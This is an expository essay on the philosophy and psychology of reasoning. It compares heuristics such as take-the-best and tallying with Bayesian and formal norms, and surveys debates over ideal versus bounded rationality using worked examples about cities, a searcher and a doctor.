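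The most important reply is that these theorems concern the worst case. Rieskamp and Otto's learner can easily choose between two strategies she already has, and nobody needs the best possible toolbox for every environment. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon showed in 2006 that finding the best cue order for take-the-best is intractable, but ranking the cues by validity takes only counting and did well in the prediction contests. Rich and colleagues agree that real environments may be easier than the worst case, and they want researchers to identify the features that would make them easier.

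However, a defender of Bayesian reasoning can give the same reply, because inference in a Bayesian network can also be easy outside the worst case. Bayesian inference and the process that builds a toolbox should be judged by the same standard, whether that is the worst case or the environments that reasoners actually face. This argument doesn't challenge the less-is-more effects, which concern accuracy, but it does remove the general advantage in tractability that defenders of heuristics have claimed.

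## Heuristics derived from formal models

A theorist can try to derive a heuristic from a formal model instead of testing it against rivals in every environment. The theorist aims to prove that the heuristic and the model give the same answers under certain assumptions. People can then trust the heuristic where those assumptions hold.

### Take-the-best as a weighted sum

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) sets out the simplest result of this kind, which Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved. When yes-or-no cues are noncompensatory, meaning that each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all later weights, take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum that ranks the cues in the same order.

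Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition. If option A has only the first feature and option B has the other three, A scores 8 and B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The weighted sum therefore favours A, as take-the-best does. The two methods agree for any pair of options because each score is the option's row of features read as a binary number, 1000 for A and 0111 for B. The first digit where two binary numbers differ determines which is larger. With weights of 8, 5, 3 and 1, B would score 9 and win, but take-the-best would still choose A.

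The theorem does not extend to features that come in degrees. With the original weights, A might be ahead by a tenth of a point on the first feature, worth 0.8, and behind by a full point on the second, worth 4, so take-the-best and the weighted sum can disagree. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that take-the-best agrees with the weighted sum, which may itself be inaccurate.

Few real environments meet the condition. Gigerenzer and colleagues found it in 4 of the 20 data sets from the prediction contests. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 data sets with yes-or-no cues. On average, 17% of a data set's fitted sums met the condition, and in 32 of the data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet in the median data set, stopping at the first cue that distinguished the two options led to the same choice as the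 full sum for 96% of pairs.

The two agree so often because most comparisons are easy. In about half the pairs, one option was at least as good as the other on every cue, so any positive weights would give the same answer. In 87%, one option never fell behind as Şimşek counted each option's features in order, starting with the most important cue. For example, if A has the first and third of three features and B has only the second, A leads by 1, then 0, then 1. A wins with any positive weights that get smaller down the list, such as 4, 3 and 2. Take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum in these cases, and tallying either agrees or finds a tie.

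Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most small environments with scarce cues, meaning at most log₂ N cues for N objects, or at most six for 64 cities. Extra cues help tallying because they can offset errors from the first few.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

A reasoner's credences before she sees the data are her *prior*. One of the forecasters described earlier weighed a guess against the mean of n observations, each with a standard deviation of 5. If her prior has a standard deviation of s, conditionalization gives the sample mean a weight of

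n × s² / (n × s² + 25)

With 25 observations, the weight is 50% when s is 1 and about 1% when s is 0.1. As s approaches zero, so does the weight, and she becomes the forecaster who ignores the data. Ignoring information is therefore the limit of Bayesian reasoning as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

In 2018 Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved similar results for tallying and take-the-best. They start from *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise

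(sum of squared errors on known cases) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

The last term penalizes large weights. When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ has the same effect as strengthening a Gaussian prior centred on zero, because θ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

A heavy penalty alone does not produce tallying. Suppose two uncorrelated cues both distinguish the options in each of ten comparisons, and one points the right way nine times and the other six. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A penalty of θ = 10 halves both weights, and θ = 90 reduces them to 0.08 and 0.02, but the better cue still counts four times as much as the other.

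To derive tallying, Parpart and colleagues also assume that the reasoner knows in advance which way each cue points. She might know, for example, that a higher league position never makes a football team less likely to win. Her prior for each weight is then the positive half of the bell curve. As that half-curve gets narrower, the data matter less, and every weight approaches the same tiny value, about 0.8 times the width of the curve. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect her choice, so when the weights are equal she counts the cues that favor each option.

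Take-the-best requires a different model, in which the prior suppresses only what the reasoner learns about overlaps between cues. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weight of a cue with validity v approaches 2v − 1. In the earlier comparison of two imaginary cities, City A's football team gets a weight of 0.70, while City B's university and trade fair get 0.40 and 0.30, so adding up the weights gives a tie. To get take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues add a rule that only the largest weight counts. If each cue gets one vote instead, the same model becomes tallying. The strong prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlaps between cues, but its reliance on a single cue comes from the added rule.

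Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets from the contests. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the rest, with 1,000 random splits for each size. After 10 or 20 comparisons, take-the-best did better than ordinary regression in 18 of the data sets, and tallying did better in 11. But a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20. They conclude that heuristics succeed because they act like strong priors that roughly suit the environment, and that giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it.

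This is good evidence against the claim that ignoring information is best in itself, but it slightly overstates how well the intermediate priors perform. The researchers tried about 20 strengths of the prior and picked the one that scored best on the test cases, whereas a reasoner has to choose a strength beforehand. She could perhaps learn it, since the best strength was about the same for small and large samples. Parpart and colleagues also accept that the intermediate models may be intractable, so a heuristic could still be the best method a person can use.

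In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues derive heuristics from learning under limited resources. Their model learns to rely on one cue when it has the correct ranking of the cues, and to weight them equally when it has only their directions. The second result fits the derivation of tallying, which also assumes known directions.

### Uncertainty about how reliable the cues are

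*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan 2026) derives take-the-best from an agent's doubt about the reliability of her own evidence. The derivation uses *active inference*, a theory in which agents minimise expected free energy instead of maximising expected utility. Each cue helps the agent tell which option is better, but also changes her credences about how reliable her evidence is. Bogdan penalises this change, and the agent stops consulting cues when the expected penalty for another cue exceeds the information she expects from it. Unlike the costs in resource rationality, this penalty would remain even if thinking took no time or effort.

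For the agent's choices to match take-the-best exactly, each cue's odds must also exceed the product of the odds of all later cues, where a cue with validity v has odds of v/(1 − v). This is Martignon and Hoffrage's condition with the logarithms of the odds as weights.

The condition is hard to meet. The airport in the earlier example has a validity of 0.90, so its odds are 9. The odds for the team, university and trade fair are about 5.7, 2.3 and 1.9, which multiply to about 24.6. If the airport favours one city and the other three cues favour its rival, someone who treats the cues as independent should have a credence of about 0.73 that the rival is larger, but take-the-best chooses the city with the airport. With ten cues, the least valid of which is right 51% of the time, the most valid cue would have to be right more than 99.99% of the time to meet the condition.

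As Bogdan notes, this condition does not include the agent's uncertainty about reliability. When it holds, the best cue outweighs all the others together, so an ordinary Bayesian who used every cue and had no doubts about their reliability would make the same choices. The theorem also covers only comparisons in which every cue favours one of the options. This excludes the two imaginary cities, because both have an airport. An agent who always stopped after one cue would have to guess between them, while someone using take-the-best would go on to the next cue, the football team.

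The uncertainty helps explain why an agent would stop early, but rarely why she would stop after just one cue. With yes-or-no cues, Bogdan tried 1,875 combinations of settings, and stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40. In most of those 40, one cue was almost always right and the rest were little better than chance. If the agent is uncertain enough about her starting credences, the theory implies that she should look at no cues at all. A version with continuous quantities allows early stopping in more cases, but in the reported calculations the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to 5, which is still more than one.

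The most doubtful assumption is that changing one's mind about the evidence counts as a loss. Someone who discovers that her cues are unreliable has learned something useful. If she maximises expected utility, a free cue cannot lower her expected result, because she can always ignore it. Bogdan accepts that the derivation would fail if expected utility replaced expected free energy.

Bogdan also tested the theory on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions with deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events, but did not lower it on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment supports the prediction that more reasoning can hurt, but it does not show that this happens for the reason the theory proposes,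 because longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake.

### Plain beliefs that keep up with credences

Another way to save effort is to reason with plain beliefs instead of credences. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, ask whether someone who does this can still reach the beliefs that conditionalization would support. She could form beliefs from her credences and revise those beliefs when she learns something, or conditionalize on what she learns and then form beliefs. Her way of revising beliefs *tracks* conditionalization if both procedures always lead to the same beliefs.

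An obvious rule is to believe every claim whose credence meets some threshold, along with whatever follows from those claims. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The searcher who gave the concert 0.5, the museum 0.3 and home 0.2 believes that Ann is not in the museum (0.7) and not at home (0.8), and so concludes that Ann is at the concert. Then a neighbour reports that Ann is not at home. Conditionalization raises the credence in the concert to 0.625, which is below the threshold, so the searcher stops believing that Ann is there, even though the report only confirmed something that followed from that belief.

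Stricter thresholds do not solve the problem. Lin and Kelly report that when there are at least three possibilities, any thresholds below 1 lead either to this problem or to a related one. In the related problem, a person does not believe something now but would believe it after learning the answer to some question, whatever the answer was.

They therefore use an odds-based rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1996. In a simple version, one possibility beats another if it is at least twice as probable, and the searcher believes that the truth is among the possibilities that no other beats. At first, the concert beats home, because 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and no other possibility beats anything. She therefore believes that Ann is at the concert or in the museum. She can now forget her credences and remember only that the concert beats home. When she learns something, she crosses out the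 possibilities it excludes and checks whether any remaining possibility beats another.

| What the searcher learns | New credences | Belief with a threshold of 0.7 | Belief with the odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | concert 0.5, museum 0.3, home 0.2 | concert | concert or museum |
| Ann is not at home | concert 0.625, museum 0.375 | concert or museum | concert or museum |
| Ann is not in the museum | concert 0.71, home 0.29 | concert | concert |
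| Ann is not at the concert | museum 0.6, home 0.4 | museum or home | museum or home |

The odds rule tracks conditionalization because excluding some possibilities does not change the odds between the others. In the last row, the searcher gives up her belief that Ann is out, even though the news was compatible with it. Under AGM, the standard logical theory of belief revision (named for its founders' initials), she would keep the belief and conclude that Ann is in the museum. Lin and Kelly defend giving it up in cases like this, since the concert was her main reason for thinking that Ann was out. They prove that no sensible rule for three or more possibilities can both track conditionalization and satisfy AGM.

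A drawback of the odds rule is that beliefs depend on how the person divides up the question. If the searcher splits the concert into the stalls and the balcony, with a credence of 0.25 in each, no location is still twice as probable as home, so she stops believing that Ann is out, although she has learned nothing. In a companion paper, Lin and Kelly prove that only trivial rules make beliefs independent of the question.

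Hannes Leitgeb proposed instead that one believe the strongest claim whose credence would stay above a threshold whatever compatible evidence one learned. This rule also tracks conditionalization. With a threshold of ½, the searcher again starts by believing that Ann is at the concert or in the museum. If she learns that Ann is not at home, she will believe that Ann is at the concert, and if she learns that Ann is at home, she will believe that. Either way she will believe that Ann is not in the museum, but she does not believe it now. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski 2025) describes exactly which patterns of revision this rule can produce. No ranking of the possibilities by plausibility can reproduce them, and Mierzewski suggests that they implicitly contain a good deal of information about probabilities. Leitgeb's rule may therefore save less effort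 than the searcher's short list.

### Heuristics as logic programs

Logicians have also expressed heuristics as *logic programs*, which are lists of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". In these programs, "not p" means that the program cannot prove p. In 2023 logicians described which logic programs correspond to fast-and-frugal trees, heuristics that go through yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can stop after each answer. We can also write take-the-best as a logic program. One rule is "if X has an airport and Y does not, choose X", and the next applies only if having an airport does not distinguish X from Y.

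The translation fits well in two respects. Someone who uses take-the-best treats an unknown feature as absent, just as a logic program treats a claim it cannot prove as false. Conclusions are also provisional in both. If the reasoner learns that Y has an airport after all, she withdraws her choice of X, whereas in classical logic a new premise never invalidates an inference. It therefore makes sense to contrast heuristics with logic only if "logic" means classical logic.

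But the translation assumes almost nothing about the environment, so we can't use it to predict when a heuristic will work. A program that always picks the city without an airport is just as acceptable a logic program.

### What a derivation achieves

The results about weights and priors are more informative because they predict when heuristics will fail. Take-the-best should do worse when several weaker cues can outweigh the best one. A heuristic that acts like an extremely strong prior should lose its advantage as data accumulate. In Parpart and colleagues' analysis of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 comparisons but worse after 100.

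None of these results shows that anyone reasons by the formal model. If take-the-best and a weighted sum always agree, we can't tell from people's choices which one they use. Researchers need problems on which the methods disagree, or other evidence such as response times. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes an experiment that used both. The researchers classified 59% of participants as adding up weighted cues and 29% as using take-the-best, and those who weighted the cues were more accurate and no slower. Parpart and colleagues raise the possibility that people who seemed to use a heuristic in earlier experiments were using a more sophisticated method that gives similar answers.

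A theorist with enough freedom to choose priors can also derive almost any rule. Someone who is nearly certain that cities with names later in the alphabet are larger should judge Zurich larger than Berlin. Her prior is coherent, but nothing we know about cities supports it. A derivation therefore helps justify a heuristic only if there is independent evidence for the prior it assumes, such as measurements of how cues and outcomes are related in the environment where people will use the heuristic.

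## Whether ideal and bounded rationality are one standard or two

A formal model can justify a heuristic even if nobody could reason by the model itself. Philosophers disagree about what such an unattainable standard is for. Suppose a doctor's patients each have exactly one of three diseases. She looks for one telling sign and gives a credence of 0.8 to the disease it points to. She then compares that disease with each of the other two, and gives each of those two a credence of 0.2. Her credences add up to 1.2, but the disease she ranks first is correct for 90% of her patients.

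She could instead try to combine all the signs by Bayes' rule. Her credences would then be coherent, but she would make so many mistakes in the time she has that her first choice would be right in only 70% of cases.

| Method | Credences | First choice is right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her quick rule | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Her hurried calculation | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 70% | 0.48 |
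| An ideal agent with the same evidence | 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 95% | 0.10 |

### One ranking, different circumstances

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of ideal agents against three complaints. The first is that it changes the subject, because we ordinarily call many people rational and no human meets the ideal. The second is that its norms violate "ought implies can". The third is that the norms are pointless, because a careful reasoner and a conspiracy theorist both break them.

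Her answer relies on a standard theory of "ought", on which people ought to do the best thing possible in the circumstances. What they ought to do therefore depends on how we rank the possibilities and which circumstances we hold fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. She ought to return them by then. But if she is an hour from the library at 5:40, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, because in the second we hold fixed that she will be late.

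Similarly, Carr argues that a person ought never to forget evidence, but that a person who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what she remembers. Theories of ideal and bounded rationality use the same ranking, but only theories of bounded rationality hold some of the reasoner's mental limits fixed. The doctor ought to have the ideal agent's credences if we hold none of her limits fixed, but she ought to use the quick rule if we hold her speed of calculation fixed.

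A defender of heuristics could agree so far. But Carr also claims that only ideal assessments are *normatively robust*, meaning that they do not rest on convention and that there is a privileged way to settle anything in them that depends on context. A convention, such as driving on the left, is a regular practice that helps people coordinate, though some other practice would have worked equally well.

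### Rationality as a convention

Carr bases much of her case on the work of the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, who asks in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations* (2012) why people call beliefs irrational. Presumably the purpose is to help us believe what is true, yet people also criticise beliefs they know to be reliable. In an example by Laurence BonJour, a clairvoyant called Norman forms reliable beliefs without any idea that he has this power, and many people call his beliefs irrational.

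The same puzzle arises for logic. In *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, Dogramaci (2013) imagines Fermat inferring his last theorem from the axioms of arithmetic in a single step. The inference is valid, but it does not seem to make his belief in the theorem rational, as an inference by modus ponens can.

To explain the difference, Dogramaci imagines a team of mathematicians with one member who makes such leaps. The others cannot check the leaps, so they have to prove each result in the ordinary way before relying on it, and the gifted member saves them no work. If everyone uses the same basic rules, each can safely trust what the others report. On Dogramaci's view, which he calls *epistemic communism*, people call beliefs rational or irrational to get one another to follow the shared rules. He concludes that no theory can explain why certain rules of deduction are the rational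 ones.

Carr thinks this conclusion threatens only theories of bounded rationality. Limited people can adopt only a few of the valid rules, and many small sets of rules would serve them equally well, so a community has to settle on one. An ideal agent can adopt every valid rule, so it doesn't have to choose among such sets.

Carr's reply is stronger for logic than for learning from evidence. One person might want to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before being 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses. Another might need only 19. More computing power would not determine who is right, because an ideal agent needs starting credences too. She allows that some theories of ideal credences might therefore also rest partly on convention.

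Under epistemic communism, the answer for the doctor depends on her colleagues. If they all use the quick rule and know its record, they can rely on one another's diagnoses. But if a colleague takes her credence of 0.2 in a rival disease to mean one patient in five, he will be misled, because only about one in twenty of these patients has it.

### Which limits are an excuse

Carr also asks why some mental limits excuse a reasoner and others do not. We usually excuse people for having small memories and thinking slowly, but not for delusions, bias or overrating their own driving. How common a limit is cannot explain the difference, because some of the limits we don't excuse are just as widespread as those we do. Whether people can reduce a limit cannot explain it either, because they can also reduce the excused ones by practising logic and learning memory tricks. She concludes that theorists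 could have drawn the line elsewhere, so its position depends on convention or context.

Ordinary assessments of rationality also make little allowance for individuals' abilities. People with somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, seem irrational even though they cannot help it. In ethics, by contrast, we adjust for ability. Jeff Bezos might have a duty to give away $123 billion, but people who don't have that much money have no such duty.

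### Thorstad's five theses

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies to Carr by setting out an approach with five theses:

1. **Bounds matter.** Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and nobody has to carry out reasoning that is beyond them. Effort matters too. Someone who could walk from Oxford to London may still be irrational not to take the train.
2. **Rationality concerns procedures.** Theorists should pay at least as much attention to how people inquire as to what they end up believing. To say how quickly someone should respond to new evidence, for example, we first have to know how she should think about it.
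3. **Rational thinking is often heuristic.** Heuristics can save effort, they may be all a person can manage, and sometimes they are more accurate.
4. **Rationality is relative to an environment.** A heuristic is rational where it works well, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is rational everywhere.
5. **Many apparent errors can be vindicated.** A method that is rational for people to use will sometimes lead them to break a formal norm.

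*Inquiry under bounds* summarizes Thorstad's approach and contrasts it with the "Standard Picture", on which rationality consists entirely of consistency or coherence. It objects that this view makes the same demands on toddlers, adults and toads. When experiments show that people violate these demands, Thorstad thinks we should sometimes blame the theory rather than the people.

The fifth thesis applies directly to the doctor. Her incoherence is a by-product of the better of the two methods available to her. This does not make her credences rational if we evaluate methods and their results separately, as Thorstad prefers to do. A poor method can also lead to a well-supported belief. In an example from *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a security manager has overwhelming evidence of shoplifting after one hour of video but watches another sixteen. Her belief is well supported, but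 the extra hours were wasted.

Thorstad points out that none of his theses mentions conventions. A theorist can, for instance, combine these theses with the aim of being as accurate as possible, and can adjust for what each person is able to do. He proposes holding fixed the limits of a person's *cognitive architecture*, the features of her mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of her short-term memory but not the beliefs now in it. On this proposal, slow thinking is an excuse and overconfidence is a failing, as most people would say.

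The proposal makes a sensible distinction, but it does not fit well with one of Thorstad's reasons for it: people cannot change their mental architecture at the moment of choice. They cannot learn a new method at that moment either, even if their architecture would let them learn it later.

### Two kinds of ideal

Thorstad accepts that bounded rationality needs ideals, but distinguishes two kinds. The first, which he calls a *p-ideal*, is the most perfect state that beings like us could reach. He takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Pasnau. An example is Descartes's *scientia*, a body of knowledge in which everything is certain and evident. A theorist who starts from a p-ideal must then decide how much of it to expect from people in everyday life.

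The second kind is a *normative standard*, a rule for evaluating particular beliefs or methods, such as "use the most accurate method available to you". We apply it by describing a person's mind and environment and working out what the rule permits her to do.

Thorstad argues that a normative standard is more useful for explaining apparent errors such as probability matching, in which people choose as if they drew one sample before each guess. If the p-ideal is to survey everything in one's memory, drawing a single sample is as far from it as possible. A standard that weighs accuracy against effort can explain why one sample may be enough.

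### A hard theorem

In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes proposes one condition for everyone. It is rational for a person to have a belief about something if and only if they can have a reliably held belief about it. On this view, someone who cannot should suspend judgment for that reason.

Hughes's main example is Theorem X, which is true but extremely hard to prove and not yet discovered. SuperMind, an imagined perfect thinker, proves it without effort, so it should believe the theorem. Hughes could only guess, so he should suspend judgment. Likewise, if the evidence makes rain in Paris exactly 0.67745 likely, SuperMind should believe exactly that, while Hughes should believe only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8. In his view, this makes him no less rational than SuperMind. He compares himself to someone with poor eyesight who sees only a blur and declines to say how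 many fingers the optician is holding up.

The account depends on what "can" means. With many years of study and drugs that do not yet exist, Hughes could perhaps prove the theorem. He therefore considers only what would happen in situations very similar to the actual one, and sometimes only in some of those. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout need not work out 9 × 12, though he could easily do so if he pulled over. But someone who does not want to believe that a friend committed murder has no such excuse for ignoring the evidence.

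Hughes admits that he does not know what separates these cases and suggests starting from our judgments about which attitudes are rational. This leaves part of Carr's challenge unanswered, because if we use those judgments to decide which limits count, we cannot then use the limits to explain why the judgments are correct.

His reply about conventions is more convincing. An ordinary person who jumps from the axioms to Fermat's theorem is guessing, and guessing is unreliable even when the inference happens to be valid. Someone who could see that the theorem follows would be like a person with an eagle's eyesight who spots a rabbit two miles away. The neighbours' scepticism would not make that person's belief in the rabbit irrational.

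Hughes also denies that the limits fall into two groups, one that excuses people and one that does not. Slow thinking is a good reason to suspend judgment, and a person who knows she is biased may also be right to do so. But neither limit excuses forming a bad belief, whether by guessing or through bias. On this view, delusions seem irrational even in people who cannot help them because the resulting beliefs are unreliable. The view also means that "ought implies can" has exceptions, because a person may be required to give up a belief that she cannot give up.

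The doctor's belief in her first choice is rational on this account if being right 90% of the time is reliable enough, which Hughes leaves open. He does not extend the account to credences, but his example about rain suggests how to do so. Although the doctor cannot reliably judge exact probabilities, she could reliably judge that the leading disease has a probability above 0.75 and that each of the others is below 0.25. These claims can all be true together, and her mistake would then be giving more precise probabilities than she can reliably judge.

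### Heuristics as the best available method

In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan (2021) defends heuristics without proposing a new kind of rationality. He argues that heuristics are often the most rational methods for limited reasoners because they are often the most accurate, and accuracy matters most in the relevant cases. He thinks it is fair to compare heuristics with people's attempts to follow ideal rules, since nobody can follow those rules perfectly. He cites a 2005 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues in which the take-the-best heuristic gave more accurate medical diagnoses than methods that used more information.

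An ideal adviser who knew the doctor's limits would therefore tell her to use the quick rule. Karlan calls this a *local maximum*, the best she can reach, but it is still below the ideal agent, whose rules remain the standard for judging how well she is doing. He gives two reasons for keeping that standard. First, valid deduction from true premises leads to true conclusions in any environment, whereas heuristics may fail in unfamiliar ones. Second, blame depends on whether people's beliefs were justified. Someone who serves a guest petrol, believing it is gin, has a good excuse only if the belief was reasonable.

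Karlan goes too far when he concludes that human reasoning is "about as rational as it can be, given our cognitive limitations". The success of short lessons on natural frequencies suggests that many people could reason better than they do, even with those limitations.

### When attitudes should clash

Many philosophers distinguish *substantive rationality*, which is responding correctly to one's evidence and other reasons, from *structural rationality*, which is having attitudes that fit together. Alex Worsnip argues that people deciding what to believe or do should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits. For example, someone deciding how to spend the evening should not even consider intending both to drive home and not to.

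In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Daoust objects that this is bad advice for imperfect people. He imagines Anna, who knows that the chance of P is 0.6 but cannot get her credence in P below 0.8. As in the second-best problem for approximate coherence, she can expect to be more accurate with a credence of 0.4 in not-P, which matches the chance, than with the 0.2 that would make her coherent. She also knows her own mind perfectly, so she chooses to be incoherent for a good reason.

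In another version, without numbers, Anna's evidence strongly supports P, but she cannot bring herself to believe it, so she suspends judgment. She can still admit that she has decisive reasons to believe P. Many philosophers would call it incoherent to admit this while suspending judgment, but if she refused to admit it, she would be ignoring even more of her evidence.

Daoust thinks coherence and responding to evidence can be connected like the two parts of a duty to visit your grandmother on Sunday and phone her first to say you are coming. The duty is to do both together, so if you know you will not go, you should not phone.

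A defender of coherence could say that Anna has a duty to be coherent but that accuracy outweighs it. Daoust replies that outweighed duties usually leave some discomfort, as when we break a promise for a good reason, whereas Anna would feel no pull towards coherence. He does not consider this reply conclusive, and it is doubtful, because someone who noticed that her credences were 0.8 and 0.4 might well feel uneasy about them.

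Daoust also argues that a person choosing between methods may take the more accurate one even if it leads to more incoherence. This supports the doctor's quick rule. But unlike Anna, the doctor can change any of her credences afterwards. Subtracting a fifteenth from each makes them coherent, at about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, and reduces her squared error by 0.013 whichever disease the patient has. Dividing each by 1.2 also makes them coherent, but it raises her average squared error from 0.24 to 0.27 because it lowers her credence in the usually correct disease too much. Her incoherence is therefore excusable only if the right correction would take too much effort or she is likely to pick the wrong one.

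### One kind of rationality or two

Thorstad offers two readings of his first thesis, that bounds matter. On the *weak reading*, ideal and bounded rationality are different kinds of assessment, and both can be correct. The doctor's credences fall short of the ideal, but her method is the best available to her. On the *strong reading*, there is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on a person's limits. Thorstad is inclined towards the strong reading but does not rule out the weak one. He points out that we have no special sense of "rational action" that ignores the limits of people's bodies.

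We sometimes evaluate things by standards nobody can meet. The best move in a chess position is the best even if no player could find it. But a defender of the strong reading can accept this as a fact about the move without calling the player irrational. She can also accept that the evidence makes the doctor's first choice 95% likely without calling the doctor irrational for having a credence of 0.8. To this extent, the two readings differ only about how to use the word "rational".

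A more substantial disagreement is about whether a theory of bounded rationality needs an account of the ideal. Carr thinks it needs one, along with psychological research on people's limits and facts about their conventions. But she also holds that the ideal norms determine only the top of the ranking, and that the rest is largely conventional. If so, knowing what an ideal agent would believe may not help us rank the methods people can use. Amartya Sen objected to theories of perfect justice on similar grounds, arguing that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world.

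Carr replies that if the conventions are supposed to help people reach the truth, people with fewer limits would do better with other conventions, and people with no limits would do best with the ideal norms. This explains why someone who cares about truth should be interested in the ideal, but it does not answer Sen's point about comparisons. We can tell that the doctor's quick rule is better than her hurried calculation by comparing their average errors, without the ideal agent's row in the table. The theory of ideal credences is useful to her in a different way, because it shows that some coherent credences are certain to be more accurate than the ones her rule produces, and that she can reach them by subtracting instead of dividing.

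## Joining the two kinds of rule in explanation, justification and advice

The doctor uses a heuristic when she looks for one telling sign, and a formal norm when she then subtracts a fifteenth from each of her credences. People often claim that these two kinds of rule conflict. In his 2019 article, Sturm argues that this claim conflates different issues, and he introduces two sets of distinctions to separate them.

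### Three relations at three levels

Sturm distinguishes three ways in which conceptions of rationality can be related. One may *eliminate* another, so that anyone who accepts the first has to give up the second. Two may be *compatible*, so that a person can accept both, or *complementary*, so that each supplies something the other lacks. These relations can hold in explaining how people reason, in justifying norms, or in prescribing how to reason. Sturm argues that formal norms and heuristics are compatible and complementary in explanation and justification, but probably not in prescription.

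The same finding can have different consequences at each level. In his interview with Polonioli, Sturm mentioned the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between lotteries in a way that fits no assignment of utilities. If we read expected utility theory as a description, these choices are counterexamples and psychologists need a better theory. If we read it as a norm, the choices may show only that people have conflicting intuitions about how to choose.

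The table applies the distinctions to an investor with fifty funds and ten years of returns. She could split her money equally among the funds (the 1/N rule) or use Markowitz's optimising method.

| | One rule eliminates the other | The rules are compatible | The rules are complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | All investors use the same rule | Some investors split equally and others optimise | 1/N describes what she does, and a statistical model explains why it works |
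| Justification | If 1/N is a good rule, expected utility is not a standard | She can use 1/N and judge the result by expected utility | Expected utility measures success, and market data show which rule succeeds |
| Prescription | She should use one rule and ignore the other | She should use 1/N for some decisions and optimise for others | She should use both rules in the same decision |

Sturm's general conclusion favours the last two columns for explanation and justification, but not for prescription.

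### Explaining what people do

Gigerenzer and Sturm report that about half of ordinary people rely intuitively on 1/N, dividing their money equally among the funds, so neither rule can explain every investor's behaviour. The rules also explain different things. 1/N explains how such an investor arrived at her portfolio, but we need the statistics of estimation errors to explain why the habit serves her well.

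The result alone may not show which rule someone used, as with take-the-best and a weighted sum. In *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, Elqayam and Evans (2011) similarly warn psychologists against what they call the *ought-is fallacy*, inferring from a correct answer that the person reasoned carefully, when she may have guessed or used a heuristic.

Elqayam and Evans want to remove norms from basic research on thinking, while keeping formal theories as a source of hypotheses. They take linguistics as their model. A linguist can describe the grammar of African American Vernacular English, which allows "I don't know nothing", without asking whether it is good English. Psychologists, by contrast, spent decades testing people who had no training in logic, without teaching them any, and treated as a bias every influence on their answers except logical form. Elqayam and Evans ask why researchers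 did not start with people who learn to reason expertly in law, medicine or engineering.

In a reply printed with Elqayam and Evans's article, Theodora Achourioti, Andrew Fugard and Keith Stenning argue that psychologists need norms even to identify what people are doing. A driver can ignore the traffic laws and still be driving, but the rules of chess define the game, so someone who ignores them is not playing it. Suppose a participant reads that some bankers are golfers and some golfers are rich. If she treats this as an argument to test, she should deny that it proves some bankers are rich, because the rich golfers may be other people. If she thinks the speaker is helpfully describing a situation, she may reasonably take the rich golfers to include bankers. Researchers have to know which task she is doing before they can interpret her answer.

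Other replies are similar. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) argues that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. According to a summary in Middlebury College's *Open Peer Commentary*, Hahn defends norms as tools for interpreting behaviour.

These replies show that psychologists need norms, but not that people ought to follow them. A linguist needs the grammar of a dialect to tell a slip of the tongue from ordinary usage, and can use it without recommending the dialect. Similarly, a psychologist can use classical logic to identify one of the tasks a participant might have taken on, and a heuristic to describe how she carries it out. This is enough to make logic and the heuristic complementary in explanation.

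### Justifying a norm and applying it

The obvious objection to using heuristics as norms is that it confuses justifying a rule with applying it. Gigerenzer and Sturm illustrate the distinction with a tax law that does not cover foreigners who pay their taxes elsewhere. If a judge applies the law to such a foreigner, we blame the judge and keep the law. Similarly, they treat the conjunction rule as a truth of probability theory that may be the wrong rule to apply when someone asks about Linda and means "plausible" by "probable".

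Moral philosophers make a related distinction between a standard of right action and a procedure for deciding what to do. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A paramedic at a crash has no time to work out which act that is, so she treats the worst injured first. Her rule can be the best one to follow even if the happiness her acts produce determines whether they are right. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite Dieter Birnbacher, who calls the standard an "ideal" norm and the procedure a "practical" norm. The corresponding view about rationality is that expected utility is the ideal norm and heuristics are practical ones.

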